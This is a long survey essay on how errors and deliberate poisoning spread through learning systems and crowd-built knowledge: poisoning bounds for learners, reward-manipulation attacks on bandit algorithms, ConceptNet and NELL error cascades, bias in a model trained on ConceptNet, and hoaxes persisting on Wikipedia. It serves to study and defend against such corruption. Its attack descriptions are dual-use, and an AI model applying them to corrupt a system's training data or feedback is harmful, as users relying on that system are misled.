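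The 11.1% limit applies to a program that must always give the same answer to the same question. In the example, an assistant that answered sale-item questions at random would get about half of them wrong, or 5.6% of all questions, though a shop would presumably prefer an assistant that said it was unsure. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that in general randomised learners can get as close as they like to half the old limit with a reasonable number of examples, but can go no lower. This answered a question that researchers had posed in 1999.

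The limit is worse if an adversary can replace honest lessons as well as add false ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 honest lessons concern sale items, and a troll reverses 100 of them. The record is again evenly split, but now a wrong guess affects 20% of questions. Blanc gives 20% as the best error rate a consistent learner can guarantee here, and proves that a randomised learner can reach 15%. Players could do this kind of damage in John Walker's version of Animal, where they could remove a correct entry by contradicting it.

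These results concern the overall error rate, but a troll may care about only one item. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks (2022)* points out this gap in the classic work. If one honest lesson in 10,000 concerns a particular product, a troll can match it with about one lesson in 10,000. The assistant's overall accuracy would still look excellent while its answer about that product was no better than a guess. However, Kearns and Li's learner has only the lessons to go on, whereas the shop has a written returns policy, which would settle the returns question however many lessons the troll supplied.

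### Feedback that fixes a live learner on a bad choice

Some systems learn from scores instead of stated facts. A bandit algorithm, for example, repeatedly chooses among options, such as news articles or advertisements, and learns from the score each choice receives. It usually picks the option that has done best so far, but sometimes tries another whose poor results may have been due to chance. As evidence builds up, it experiments less.

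*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can steer a learning system by altering the scores it receives. Suppose an assistant can give answer A or answer B to a common question. Users prefer A, but an attacker wants the assistant to give B. Whenever the assistant tries A, the attacker lowers the score just enough to keep A's average below B's, and leaves B's scores alone. The assistant settles on B and tries A less often over time, so the attacker has to intervene less and less.

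The total change the attacker has to make therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million would roughly double it. If the attacker instead raised B's scores, they would have to interfere in nearly every round.

In one simulation with 10,000 rounds, the program chose the worse option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, an algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Under attack, it chose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the interference came near the beginning. Early feedback matters so much because the algorithms rarely retry an option that looks bad at the start, so they collect little evidence that it is good.

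Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, later reduced the total change an attacker must make to the rewards to mislead UCB. It is now roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Zuo proved that an attacker could not do much better. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can also steer bandit algorithms designed for rewards that follow no fixed pattern. These algorithms make few assumptions about how rewards arise, but they still treat the scores they receive as the real ones.

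Robust algorithms can keep the harm in proportion to the attack. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who secretly changes which option the system tries. They bounded their algorithm's regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. If the attacker's total effort over T rounds is at most A, the regret grows no faster than the larger of log T and A. A small attack can therefore do only a little damage, while it might make an unprotected algorithm choose wrongly almost every time. But the operator has to give the algorithm an upper limit on the attacker's effort in advance, and the operator of a public system may have no sound basis for choosing one.

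The attack by Jun and colleagues assumes more power than ordinary users have. Their attacker sees every choice and can change any score by any amount before the program receives it. Someone who had broken into a company's data systems might manage that, but a user controls only their own ratings, and a five-star scale limits how far each rating can move an average. A troll with thousands of accounts has a level of power somewhere in between. Batch learning does not rule out such attacks. Jun and colleagues describe parallel work in which an attacker corrupts stored feedback before a periodic update, which makes the updated program choose a particular option.

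### Making contributors earn influence

An operator who cannot tell trolls from helpers can still limit the harm a new account can do. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe the Influence Limiter, a 2007 algorithm that does this for systems that predict which films, books or articles a person will like.

Suppose the system is predicting whether Maria will like a film. Each time another user rates the film, the algorithm records how far that rating moved the prediction. When Maria later gives her own rating, the algorithm checks whether each earlier change brought the prediction closer to hers. It then increases the influence that users have over her future recommendations if their ratings improved the prediction, and reduces it if their ratings made the prediction worse.

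A new account starts with almost no influence. The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and c, the total damage to allow, measured as added prediction error. Each account can do at most c/n more harm than the good it has already done. With n at 1,000 and c at 1, a new account can add at most 0.001 of error, and a thousand together can add at most 1. A troll may rate honestly for months and then use the influence it has gained to rate dishonestly, but the net damage stays within the same limit. Predictions for individual items can still be badly wrong, because the guarantee covers only the total.

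This protection also makes the system ignore some good advice from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine user is at most on the order of log(n/c). Raising n from a thousand accounts to a million, with c at 1, roughly doubles that bound. They also prove that every method with the same protection has a loss of this order in the worst case. An attacker can create accounts that rate at random, and the system needs many ratings to tell such an account from a well-informed user. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, a system that is safe from them must ignore everybody. Operators therefore need to make accounts scarce, for example with a fee or an identity check.

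The loss would be especially serious in a shared record where an expert joins to correct one entry and never returns, because that person would have had no chance to earn influence before making the correction. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. A troll can predict how a false rating will change the way the system interprets later ones, and Resnick and Sami leave that kind of attack as an open problem.

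The algorithm also needs to find out later who was right. This is easy for films, because Maria's own rating is the truth about what she likes. But the algorithm may never find out whether a factual claim was right. A customer whom the shop's assistant wrongly turns away on day 20 may go home, so nobody reports that the 14-day rule was false. Checking against other users' opinions would not fix this, because people who shared a common misconception would gain influence each time they agreed, and an expert who disagreed would lose it.

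## Sampling audits of knowledge bases built by volunteers

Researchers have checked random samples of entries in Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT Media Lab project begun in 2000 to collect facts that everybody knows but few people write down. Havasi, Speer and Alonso point out in *ConceptNet 3* that a person who mentions buying groceries rarely adds that they used money. A program that learns only from ordinary text may therefore miss the connection.

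Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, describes a website that collected commonsense knowledge from the public through about 25 activities. Some gave visitors a sentence to complete, such as "A hammer is for ____". Others showed a very short story, such as one in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor, and let visitors type anything a reader would need to know to understand it. One reply was "People with colds sneeze." Answers to the fill-in sentences were clearer and easier for a program to analyse, but Singh kept the free text because fixed sentences would have collected only the kinds of knowledge the designers had thought of. By 2002, about 8,000 people had contributed about 400,000 items.

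### Seven judges and 1% of the database

In the same year, Singh and five colleagues published an audit of the collection. Seven judges examined 3,245 items, about 1% of the collection, and marked 12.3% as garbage. They also set aside some items as nonstandard, which brought the total discarded to 606, or 18.7%. (*Volunteers Created the Web* (Vanderwende, 2005) gives 19.6%, but this adds two percentages with different bases.) The judges rated the remaining items from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.28 for truth, 4.42 for neutrality, 4.55 for making sense and 3.26 for generality.

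Havasi and colleagues report that the judges found three quarters of the statements "largely true". If that means three quarters of the items the judges rated, only about 61% of the whole sample was both usable and largely true.

A random sample of this size should estimate the share of garbage to within about one percentage point, provided the judges could recognise garbage. But 12.3% of 400,000 items is about 49,000, and the judges had found only about 400 of those. An operator can learn from an audit like this that a cleanup is needed, but would still have to find most of the bad items.

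The average truth rating is harder to interpret. An average of 4.28 could mean that 82% of the statements were perfectly true and 18% completely false, or that nearly all of them were slightly doubtful. The judges had no answer key, so they would probably have accepted any misconception they shared with the contributors. The ratings also don't show whether any program had used the false statements.

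Statements with little content can also get high truth ratings. Vanderwende, a researcher at Microsoft, used the same four scales on 300 statements that a program had extracted from dictionary definitions. They averaged 4.83 for truth, compared with 4.28 for the volunteers' statements, but only 2.4 for generality. One example was "Some people stay away", which is hard to dispute but not very useful. Vanderwende had only one judge and called the results preliminary. A deeper problem was that nobody had defined common sense precisely enough to measure it. The audit used the same scale for statements that allow exceptions, such as "Birds often make nests out of grass", and statements that are true by definition, such as "Dew is wet".

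Contributors wanted to repair bad entries themselves, but the first version of the site did not let them. Singh and colleagues designed a second version that would ask people to clarify ambiguous entries, show them what the program inferred from their statements, and let them judge samples of one another's work. In 2005, Vanderwende had not yet seen the judging feature online. Havasi and colleagues later described a new interface, Open Mind Commons, in which contributors could see existing statements on a topic and rate them up or down.

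### From sentences to triples

By 2004 the project had roughly 700,000 separate English sentences. A program cannot do much with sentences in that form, so the project's researchers used them to build ConceptNet, a network of facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. The software compares each sentence with a list of patterns, so "A dolphin is a kind of fish" matches the pattern for the relation IsA and becomes (dolphin, IsA, fish). In ConceptNet 3, each triple keeps a link to the sentence it came from, a useful record of provenance that the large Animal tree lacked.

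The conversion can also introduce errors. To group different wordings of the same idea, ConceptNet 3 removes small words such as "a" and "of", reduces the remaining words to their stems and sorts them alphabetically. "An endangered species of plant" becomes "endang plant speci". But "a man eating a shark" and "a shark eating a man" both become "eat man shark", so anything the network stores about one also applies to the other. Havasi and colleagues accepted some accidental groupings because they found this level of detail suitable for reasoning about ambiguous text.

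Liu and Singh (2004) report that the early ConceptNet network contained over 1.6 million assertions, all generated automatically from 700,000 sentences. That averages more than two assertions per sentence, so one false sentence could produce more than one false assertion before anyone used the network to draw conclusions.

### One false statement about dolphins

Open Mind Commons used analogies to choose questions for its visitors. If two concepts appeared in the same places in many triples, the program treated them as similar. When it had a fact about one but not the other, it generated a question about the missing fact.

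Suppose the network already records that dolphins, porpoises and whales live in the sea, can swim and have fins. A helper adds "A dolphin is a kind of fish." The program has no such statement about porpoises, but its records for them resemble those for dolphins, so it asks the next visitor whether a porpoise is a kind of fish. If the visitor shares the helper's mistake and says yes, the network gains a second false statement. A visitor who knows that porpoises aren't fish will say no, and ConceptNet 3 can store negative statements.

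When the program next processes whales, its records of dolphins and porpoises now both suggest that a whale is a fish. The method gives a guess more weight when several similar concepts lead to it, but here both suggestions come from one helper's mistake. That mistake also makes dolphins more similar to tuna, so the program may then ask whether dolphins lay eggs.

A person at least has to answer each of these questions, whereas a program that applies rules of inference by itself has no such check. Singh describes one called REFORMULATOR, which combines English sentences to make new ones. From "Cats are mammals" and "Mammals are animals", it derives "Cats are animals". Similar reasoning from the false statement "Dolphins are fish" gives "Dolphins have scales", "Dolphins have gills" and one more conclusion for every other fact stored about fish. Some of these conclusions are true, such as that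 dolphins live in water.

Another of Singh's rules replaces a noun with a more general one, turning "My cat is sick" into "My pet is sick". This works for a particular cat, but if the program applied the rule to "A dolphin breathes air", it would conclude that a fish breathes air, so the helper's mistake would also affect what the program knows about fish. The rule can produce errors even from true statements, since "A penguin cannot fly" would become "A bird cannot fly".

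Long chains of inference are more fragile because every fact they use must be right. In Singh's main demonstration, a user types "My cat is sick" into a search engine, and the program works out that it should search for "call a veterinarian". Apart from the user's own sentence, the chain depends on five stored facts, which Singh supplied for the demonstration. If the program had instead drawn them at random from a database in which 75% of statements are reliable, all five would be reliable only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

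The project also generated rules automatically, 1.86 million of them by 2002. The program found patterns among stored statements and applied them to new cases, so a false statement could help create a rule or have a rule applied to it. Checking every rule by hand at ten seconds each would take over 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Deleting the statement about dolphins would leave any entries derived from it in place.

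### What ConceptNet's scores measure

ConceptNet 3 gives each statement a score, starting at 1 for the person who entered it. The score rises by one when another user independently enters the same statement, and users of Open Mind Commons can also raise or lower it by one. Statements with scores of zero or below have no effect on analogies. Above zero, a statement's influence grows with the logarithm of its score, so each additional point adds less.

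The highest-scoring English statement was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people had entered independently. It is true, but it scored 101 points because people readily think of it when a website asks for common sense. Far fewer people would think to enter "Eritrea is part of Africa", which is also true. If only one person did, it would have the same score as a false statement entered by one person. Low ratings helped remove nonsense such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl", but "The president is a liar", also in the network, could gain a point from everyone who disliked the president.

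Havasi and colleagues checked the network's contents against WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by experts. Of the IsA statements they could compare, 45% had a match in WordNet, compared with 4% when they shuffled the subjects and objects at random. This shows that the volunteers had contributed a great deal of real knowledge. In a sample of ten statements without a match, which is too small to give an error rate, five were acceptable statements that WordNet lacked, such as "Cats are predators". Two were unreliable, including "Swordfish is a novel", two were vague, and the software had misread one.

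Later versions combined the volunteers' statements with many other sources. ConceptNet 5.5 had over 21 million connections, 18.1 million of them from the online dictionary Wiktionary (*ConceptNet 5.5*, 2016). We therefore can't infer the modern network's error rate from the 2002 audit, although much of the network's everyday knowledge still comes from Open Mind Common Sense and from games designed to collect facts.

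ConceptNet's scoring also changed. In a 2016 mailing-list thread, *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Speer explained that a statement's weight is the sum of the weights of its sources, which the developers had set ad hoc in the code that imports each one. According to *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019), these weights are not directly comparable: nearly all connections from WordNet have a weight of 2.0, and those from Wiktionary have 1.0.

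A page on ConceptNet's website lists one volunteer's contributions to version 5.8. One of them, "Leather is a material", has seven contributors and a weight of 4.9, which seems reasonable. But the triple (Hongkong, IsA, in china) has a weight of 2.0, the usual weight of an expert entry from WordNet. Apparently, two people typed the true sentence "Hongkong is in china", the software misread it as a statement about what kind of thing Hong Kong is, and their agreement increased the triple's weight. The page also lists the GPL, a software licence with devoted supporters, as an instance of a religious tract. That joke has a weight of 1.0, the same as an ordinary Wiktionary entry.

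These examples show only that some bad entries have the same weight as good ones. A proper test of the weights would have judges rate a sample of statements at each level. But the weights count support, much as 20Q's do, so there is little reason to expect them to separate good entries from bad reliably.

### Prejudice in the network and in a model trained on it

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, later audited ConceptNet for prejudice. They collected more than 100,000 triples from version 5.7 that mentioned any of 329 words, including terms for people's origin, gender, religion and profession. They turned each triple into a sentence and hid the group's name so that the measuring software's own biases about the group would not affect the result. One program then classified each sentence's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and another classified its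 "regard", meaning how favourably it portrays the people it describes.

The sentiment program marked 4.5% of the triples about the chosen groups as positive or negative, and the regard program marked 3.4%. The figures were much higher for some groups, with up to 17% of their triples showing negative regard. In GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken mostly from web text, the figures were 36.5% for sentiment and 38.6% for regard.

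The two programs are rough substitutes for human judgement. Mehrabi and colleagues had people label 3,000 ConceptNet statements as prejudiced, favourable or neutral, and the sentiment program agreed with them 83.1% of the time. Because most statements are neutral, a program can agree with people this often while missing most of the prejudice. The sentiment program found only 26% of the statements that people had labelled prejudiced. The regard program found 70%, but about two thirds of the statements it flagged were false alarms. The people also did not agree very closely with one another. The 4.5% and 3.4% are therefore rough estimates that could be well off in either direction.

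Mehrabi and colleagues then examined COMeT, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ConceptNet to generate new triples. They collected COMeT's ten most likely answers for each of the 329 words paired with each of 34 relations, about 112,000 triples in all. These included (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty). About 25% of the output for religious groups showed negative regard.

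Some of this may have come from sources other than ConceptNet. COMeT started from GPT, an early OpenAI model already trained on a large amount of other text. The researchers also asked for the same number of answers about every group and relation, including "Causes", so the model had to produce statements that volunteers might never have made.

To see how much the triples contributed, Mehrabi and colleagues removed every one that either program had marked as positive or negative and retrained COMeT on the rest. Human raters found 60.5% of its output neutral, up from 55.8%. Measured by the two programs, the improvement was less than one percentage point. Much of the remaining prejudice must therefore have come from GPT's earlier training or from triples that the programs had missed. The raters' score for the quality of the output fell from 55.8 to 49.9, probably in part because the filter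 removed triples with a positive or negative tone even when they were true, such as "doctors help sick people".

Earlier versions of ConceptNet filtered out some particularly unhelpful contributors to Open Mind Common Sense, but users noticed offensive associations that came from Wiktionary. A dictionary can properly explain that a word is an insult for a certain group, but ConceptNet stored only a link between the insult and the group's name, so someone who looked up an ordinary word could get a list of slurs. Version 5.8, released in 2020, leaves out definitions that Wiktionary gives labels such as "offensive" and "slur", and uses a manual blocklist for cases that Wiktionary labels inconsistently.

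This filter caused no significant change in ConceptNet's results on tests of word meaning. The test of COMeT's filter measured something different, so ConceptNet's better result doesn't show that its filter is better. This narrower filter also depends on someone having labelled the problem, and the maintainer could check the results only in English and had not looked at everything.

### A program that mostly taught itself

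Errors can multiply in a similar way when very few of them come from users. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University that reads web pages and stores what it finds as "beliefs". Its developers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL looked for phrases that tended to surround the examples, used those phrases to find new members, and then learned from the new members too. The only regular human task in this experiment was to spend a few minutes approving or rejecting the inference rules NELL proposed, and people approved 92% of them.

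After 67 days NELL had stored 242,453 beliefs. The developers had judges check 100 from each third of the run, plus 25 per period from a few individual categories and relations:

| Update cycles | All new beliefs | Card games | Cities | Which team an athlete plays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 90% correct | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 23–44 | 71% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 45–66 | 57% | 0% | 96% | 100% |

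Each percentage covers only the beliefs added in that period. The whole store was about 74% correct at the end. Part of the decline was predictable, because NELL found the easy facts first. But Carlson and colleagues also saw mistakes that led NELL to learn further mistakes.

One error began with a correct entry, "cookies" in NELL's category of baked goods. Many web pages contain the phrase "cookies are enabled in", referring to a browser, so NELL learned that whatever comes before "are enabled in" is probably a baked good. This phrase led it to "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites leave on a computer. A second part of the program, which classified names by their spelling, had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it proposed the same category. NELL accepted weaker candidates when more than one of its parts proposed them, so it stored persistent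 cookies as a baked good. The two parts were supposed to make independent errors, but the word "cookies" caused both to make the same one.

Once NELL stored a wrong entry, it used that entry as another example to learn from. This version of NELL never removed a belief, so later reading could not correct the mistake. Errors could also damage some parts of the knowledge base much more than others. Casino spam on the web filled the card-game category with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and NELL added 2,472 entries there in the last period, while its record of athletes' teams stayed accurate.

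NELL's confidence formula made it more likely to accept such errors. If c phrases supported a candidate, the program estimated the probability that it was correct as 1 − 0.5^c. One phrase gave 50%, two gave 75% and four gave about 94%, which was above the 90% NELL required from a single part of the program. But four phrases learned from the same wrong example could raise a candidate to 94% without adding any real evidence.

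A later version of NELL could also delete beliefs. In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) tested copies of NELL from 12 points between 2010 and 2016 and found that its reading had become more accurate over time. They measured how well it ranked its most confident new predictions in 31 categories and relations, so the result cannot be compared directly with the earlier fall from 90% to 57%. It still shows that a system that learns from its own output doesn't have to keep getting worse. NELL had also gained new ways of reading and more rules for checking entries against one another, so deletion alone may not explain the improvement.

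Some errors still survived. NELL classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team with high confidence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program of this kind can detect whether its beliefs are consistent but not whether they are correct. People gave NELL feedback on its beliefs 85,088 times during its first 802 update cycles, nearly always to report that a belief was wrong. That was an average of 2.4 corrections a month for each category or relation, while NELL was evaluating millions of beliefs.

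## How long errors survive in Wikipedia and Wikidata

The judges who sampled Open Mind Common Sense could count its bad entries, but they could not tell how long each one had been there. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, and each article's page history lists the time and editor of every saved edit, usually with a short comment. Anyone can compare two versions, and restoring an earlier one, which Wikipedia's editors call a revert, takes a click or two. Someone who knows that a sentence is false can therefore look up when it was added and removed, to the minute.

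Revision histories do not mark errors that nobody has noticed yet. Some researchers have therefore inserted false claims themselves and measured how long they lasted. Others have searched old versions for errors that editors eventually found, which yields far more cases.

### Planting false claims

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, then teaching at the State University of New York at Buffalo, put 13 errors into 13 Wikipedia articles. He wrote, for example, that a Disney cartoon had won an Oscar for film editing and that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. In an announcement quoted by CommerceNet, he said he planned to leave the errors for about two weeks and then fix any that remained, and he predicted that most would. Editors removed all 13 in less than three hours.

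These thirteen successes may be closer to one, because Halavais made the edits under a single pseudonym, and an editor who distrusts one change can list everything else the same account has done. The blog Silicon Valley Watcher argued that the errors might have lasted much longer if Halavais had hidden the IP address they came from.

For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted "fibs" into articles about philosophers, in a way meant to stop one discovery from exposing the others, and recorded what happened to each within 48 hours. *Fibs in Wikipedia* lists Magnus's raw data for all 36 fibs. Editors reverted 15, marked three as needing a citation, and left 18 alone. The median response time was two hours and 15 minutes, according to *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008). Sixteen of the 18 reverts and citation tags came within nine hours,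 so a fib that lasted through the first day would probably not be caught soon.

The precaution against linked discoveries only partly worked. Three editors each undid at least three of the fibs, and together they made most of the 15 reverts.

Editors tended to remove lurid false claims quickly. A claim that Søren Kierkegaard was mauled by a wild dog lasted two minutes, and one that Hegel ran naked through a foyer, chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin, lasted under eight hours. Claims about Kant's much-admired poetry and Karl Popper's cow survived. But dullness doesn't explain every survival, since nobody removed a false account of Salomon Maimon's death after a duel, even though a reference book would normally settle such a claim. Luck also affects how long a false claim lasts. One about David Hume wrestling with sportsmen in Bristol had been in place for 52 hours when a vandal filled part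 of the article with obscenities. The editor who removed them noticed the false claim and asked for a source.

Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and reports "surprisingly similar results", while calling the original methods crude. Wikipedia had changed a good deal in between, so the similarity suggests that its newer defences did little against small, plausible falsehoods. But with samples this small, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement.

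Neither test could follow the surviving fibs for long. Gregory Kohs left false claims in 30 articles over several months, and Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*, quotes his result that 63% of them, or about 19, lasted for weeks or months. One claim was that Ecuadorian students in three-piece suits led hikes around the Galápagos. The three experiments don't give a single survival rate, because survival depends so much on which claims the experimenter invents and where they put them.

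All three experiments also misled readers who had not agreed to take part, and used up volunteers' time. CommerceNet called the Halavais test a "terrible experiment", though it admired how quickly Wikipedia recovered. Silicon Valley Watcher objected that Halavais later became a vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, which sets out ethical standards for such research. Repairing the article afterwards doesn't help readers who have already left with the false fact, and the longer the experimenter waits, the more readers are misled. Magnus limited the harm by inserting small false claims about dead philosophers, but for the same reason one can infer little from his results about how long a false drug dose or an accusation against a living person would survive.

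### How many readers see the damage

In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) studied existing edits rather than planting errors. They went through nearly 58 million versions of English Wikipedia articles, saved between September 2002 and October 2006, and estimated how many times readers had viewed each one.

The study's automatic method labelled versions as damaged if an editor undid them by restoring an exact earlier version and left a comment such as "revert vandalism". Three people then judged 676 reverted versions without seeing those comments. By their majority view, 77% of the versions the method labelled as damaged were damaged, and the method found 62% of the damaged versions.

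The method identified 2.1 million incidents of damage. Editors repaired 42% of these within one estimated view, so hardly anyone saw that damage. But 11% lasted for more than 100 views, and 0.75%, or 15,756 incidents, lasted for more than 1,000. Over the whole period, about one view in 270 showed a damaged article, but by October 2006 the rate had risen to about one in 150.

An error that lasts only hours can still reach many readers. In January 2006 someone deleted all the text of the article "Message", which was then Google's top result for that word. The page stayed blank for 35 hours and received about 120,000 views. People edited it only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. Even among tens of thousands of readers, there may be no one who knows how to fix the page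 or thinks it is their job.

A partial repair can also hide the rest of the damage. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a story about a college student who told lies. The next day somebody removed the story but did not put the introduction back. It stayed missing through five more versions until an editor restored it in February 2006. Until then, the vandalism would have looked already fixed to anyone who glanced at the article's history.

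These figures probably understate false facts in particular. The judges, who could put an incident in more than one class, classed 53% of damage incidents as nonsense and 28% as offensive, both of which a passing reader can recognise. They classed 20% as misinformation, and agreed less often about this class than about any other except the leftover category "other". If three people who were looking for misinformation often disagreed about it, ordinary readers must have missed a good deal of it.

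### Why a few hoaxes last for years

Wikipedia has also had whole articles about things that do not exist. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes, discussed and deleted. Since November 2007, trusted editors have "patrolled" new articles by checking each one and either approving it or marking it as suspicious. Kumar and colleagues measured a hoax's survival from this check until someone flagged it as a hoax.

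Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survives the first day has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, and these chances keep rising as it ages.

Part of the explanation must be that patrol removes the clumsy hoaxes and leaves the better-made ones, since a hoax does not become more convincing with age. Attention also drops after the first hour, when the article is no longer on a list that someone is assigned to check and its discovery depends on a suspicious reader coming across it. The true tail is longer than these percentages imply, because the 21,218 don't include undiscovered hoaxes.

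Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes with hoaxes that patrollers caught and with genuine articles created on the same days. They counted a hoax as successful if it had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. Successful hoaxes were longer than genuine articles, with a median of 134 words against 71. The median successful hoax had 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, about as many as a genuine article, while the median failed hoax had none.

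Some hoaxers seem to have mentioned their subject in other articles before creating the hoax. Real subjects are usually mentioned in other articles long before they get their own. For three quarters of genuine articles, the first mention was over a year old when the article was created. For 24% of successful hoaxes, it was less than an hour old, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. Anonymous users had added 45% of the hoaxes' first mentions, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers themselves, logged out.

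People then saw pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and had to tell which was which without searching the web or following links. They chose correctly 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A program got 86% on the same pairs. People mostly trusted well-formatted articles, while the program could also check provenance through the creator's editing record and earlier mentions in other articles. The test is a little unfair to human editors, who can look those things up too, but it resembles how most people read.

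An error can also last because hardly anyone sees it. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* describes an article that survived for ten years and one month. No other article linked to it, and it had changed little since 2005. Hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day. But hoaxes can also survive when many people see them. Twenty-four received more than 10,000 views each, and an article on an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's official "good article" status for five years before editors exposed it in 2012.

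References can help a single false fact survive in a real article, much as formatting helps a hoax survive. The Signpost (2013), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, points out that editors often remove or tag new statements that have no reference. A falsehood is more likely to survive if it cites a real source that doesn't support it, or a source that doesn't exist, particularly a printed one that nobody can check online. On a page that no experienced editor watches, a falsehood may survive without any reference.

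### Sources that turn out to be wrong

A claim with a real reference that supports it can still be wrong if the source is wrong. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals had retracted for fraud, error or other reasons. Editors added 51.5% of these citations before the retraction, probably in good faith. They added another 20.1% after the retraction without mentioning it in the text. The remaining citations mentioned the retraction from the start.

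Problematic citations to retracted papers stayed in Wikipedia for a median of 1,344 days, or nearly four years, counting from the date when the paper was both retracted and cited. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives the medians by field: 228 days for the physical sciences, 1,846 for the health sciences and 2,720 for the life sciences. Obscene vandalism usually disappears within minutes, but the median for the health sciences is about five years, even though a program can look up retractions in a public database.

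A program called RetractionBot searches Wikipedia for citations of retracted papers and adds a notice, mainly in the reference list. Shi and colleagues did not count this notice as a correction, because many readers never reach the references. They required an editor to remove the citation or put a visible warning in the text, so their median time to correction would be shorter if they had counted the bot's notices. Editors corrected flagged citations sooner than others. The bot did not choose citations at random, so some of the difference may have another cause, but it makes sense that editors fix more of the errors that are pointed out to them.

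Papers that other scientists had cited more often took longer to correct. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because editors hesitate to challenge a source that seems authoritative.

### How a false claim acquires a source

Wikipedia asks editors to support claims with published sources, which usually catches made-up claims. The rule fails when the publication got the claim from Wikipedia. For example, somebody adds a false statement without a reference, and a hurried journalist copies it into an article without saying where it came from. Later an editor notices the missing reference, finds the journalist's article and cites it. The next editor who doubts the statement finds a newspaper that supports it, and may not check whether the newspaper or Wikipedia published it first.

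Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) retells a case that *The New Yorker* had traced. In July 2008 a user named Breves edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. The name seems to have been new, since a web search finds no earlier mention. It then appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago. By 2014 the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for the name. Editors removed it after *The New Yorker* published the story that year, nearly six years after the original edit.

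By that time several publications had called the coati a Brazilian aardvark, so the claim had become partly true. An editor who wanted to keep the name could have argued that people now used it.

Removing a false claim early doesn't necessarily break the circle. In February 2009, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, who already had ten first names, was rumoured to be Germany's next economics minister. The Local reports that an anonymous editor added an eleventh name, "Wilhelm", to his Wikipedia article, wondering "if anyone would notice". Spiegel Online, the tabloid *Bild* and many others printed the longer name. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* says that someone on Wikipedia then removed "Wilhelm". Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) describes how another editor restored it, citing one of the press stories. All this took days, and the correct removal was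 overridden under Wikipedia's own rule because the false name now had a source.

Page history can help detect circular citation. If a claim was in Wikipedia before the cited article came out, and no older source has it, the article may well have copied it from Wikipedia. The dates alone don't prove copying, because a later source can be independent, and someone has to compare them in the first place. Input calls the prevalence of circular citation practically impossible to know, since we hear only about cases where somebody checked or the hoaxer confessed.

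### Copies that a revert does not reach

Reverting an error on Wikipedia does not correct copies of it elsewhere. Search engines, voice assistants and AI models all use Wikipedia's text, and a program that copies an article during the ten minutes it is wrong will keep showing the error until it fetches the page again. Errors can therefore last longer in these systems than the short survival times given above.

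At the end of May 2018, Google's information panel for the California Republican Party listed Nazism among the party's ideologies, days before the state's primary election. Californians who searched for the party saw this under Google's name, in a panel that had no edit button or page history. Google attributed the error to vandalism on Wikipedia and removed the word after VICE News asked about it.

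Errors copied into print last even longer, because printed books can't be edited. By the time the invented Aboriginal god "Jar'Edo Wens" was exposed as a hoax in March 2015, at least one nonfiction book had listed it as real, according to Kumar and colleagues. Wikipedia dropped the coati's second name in 2014, but the name will remain in existing copies of the University of Chicago volume.

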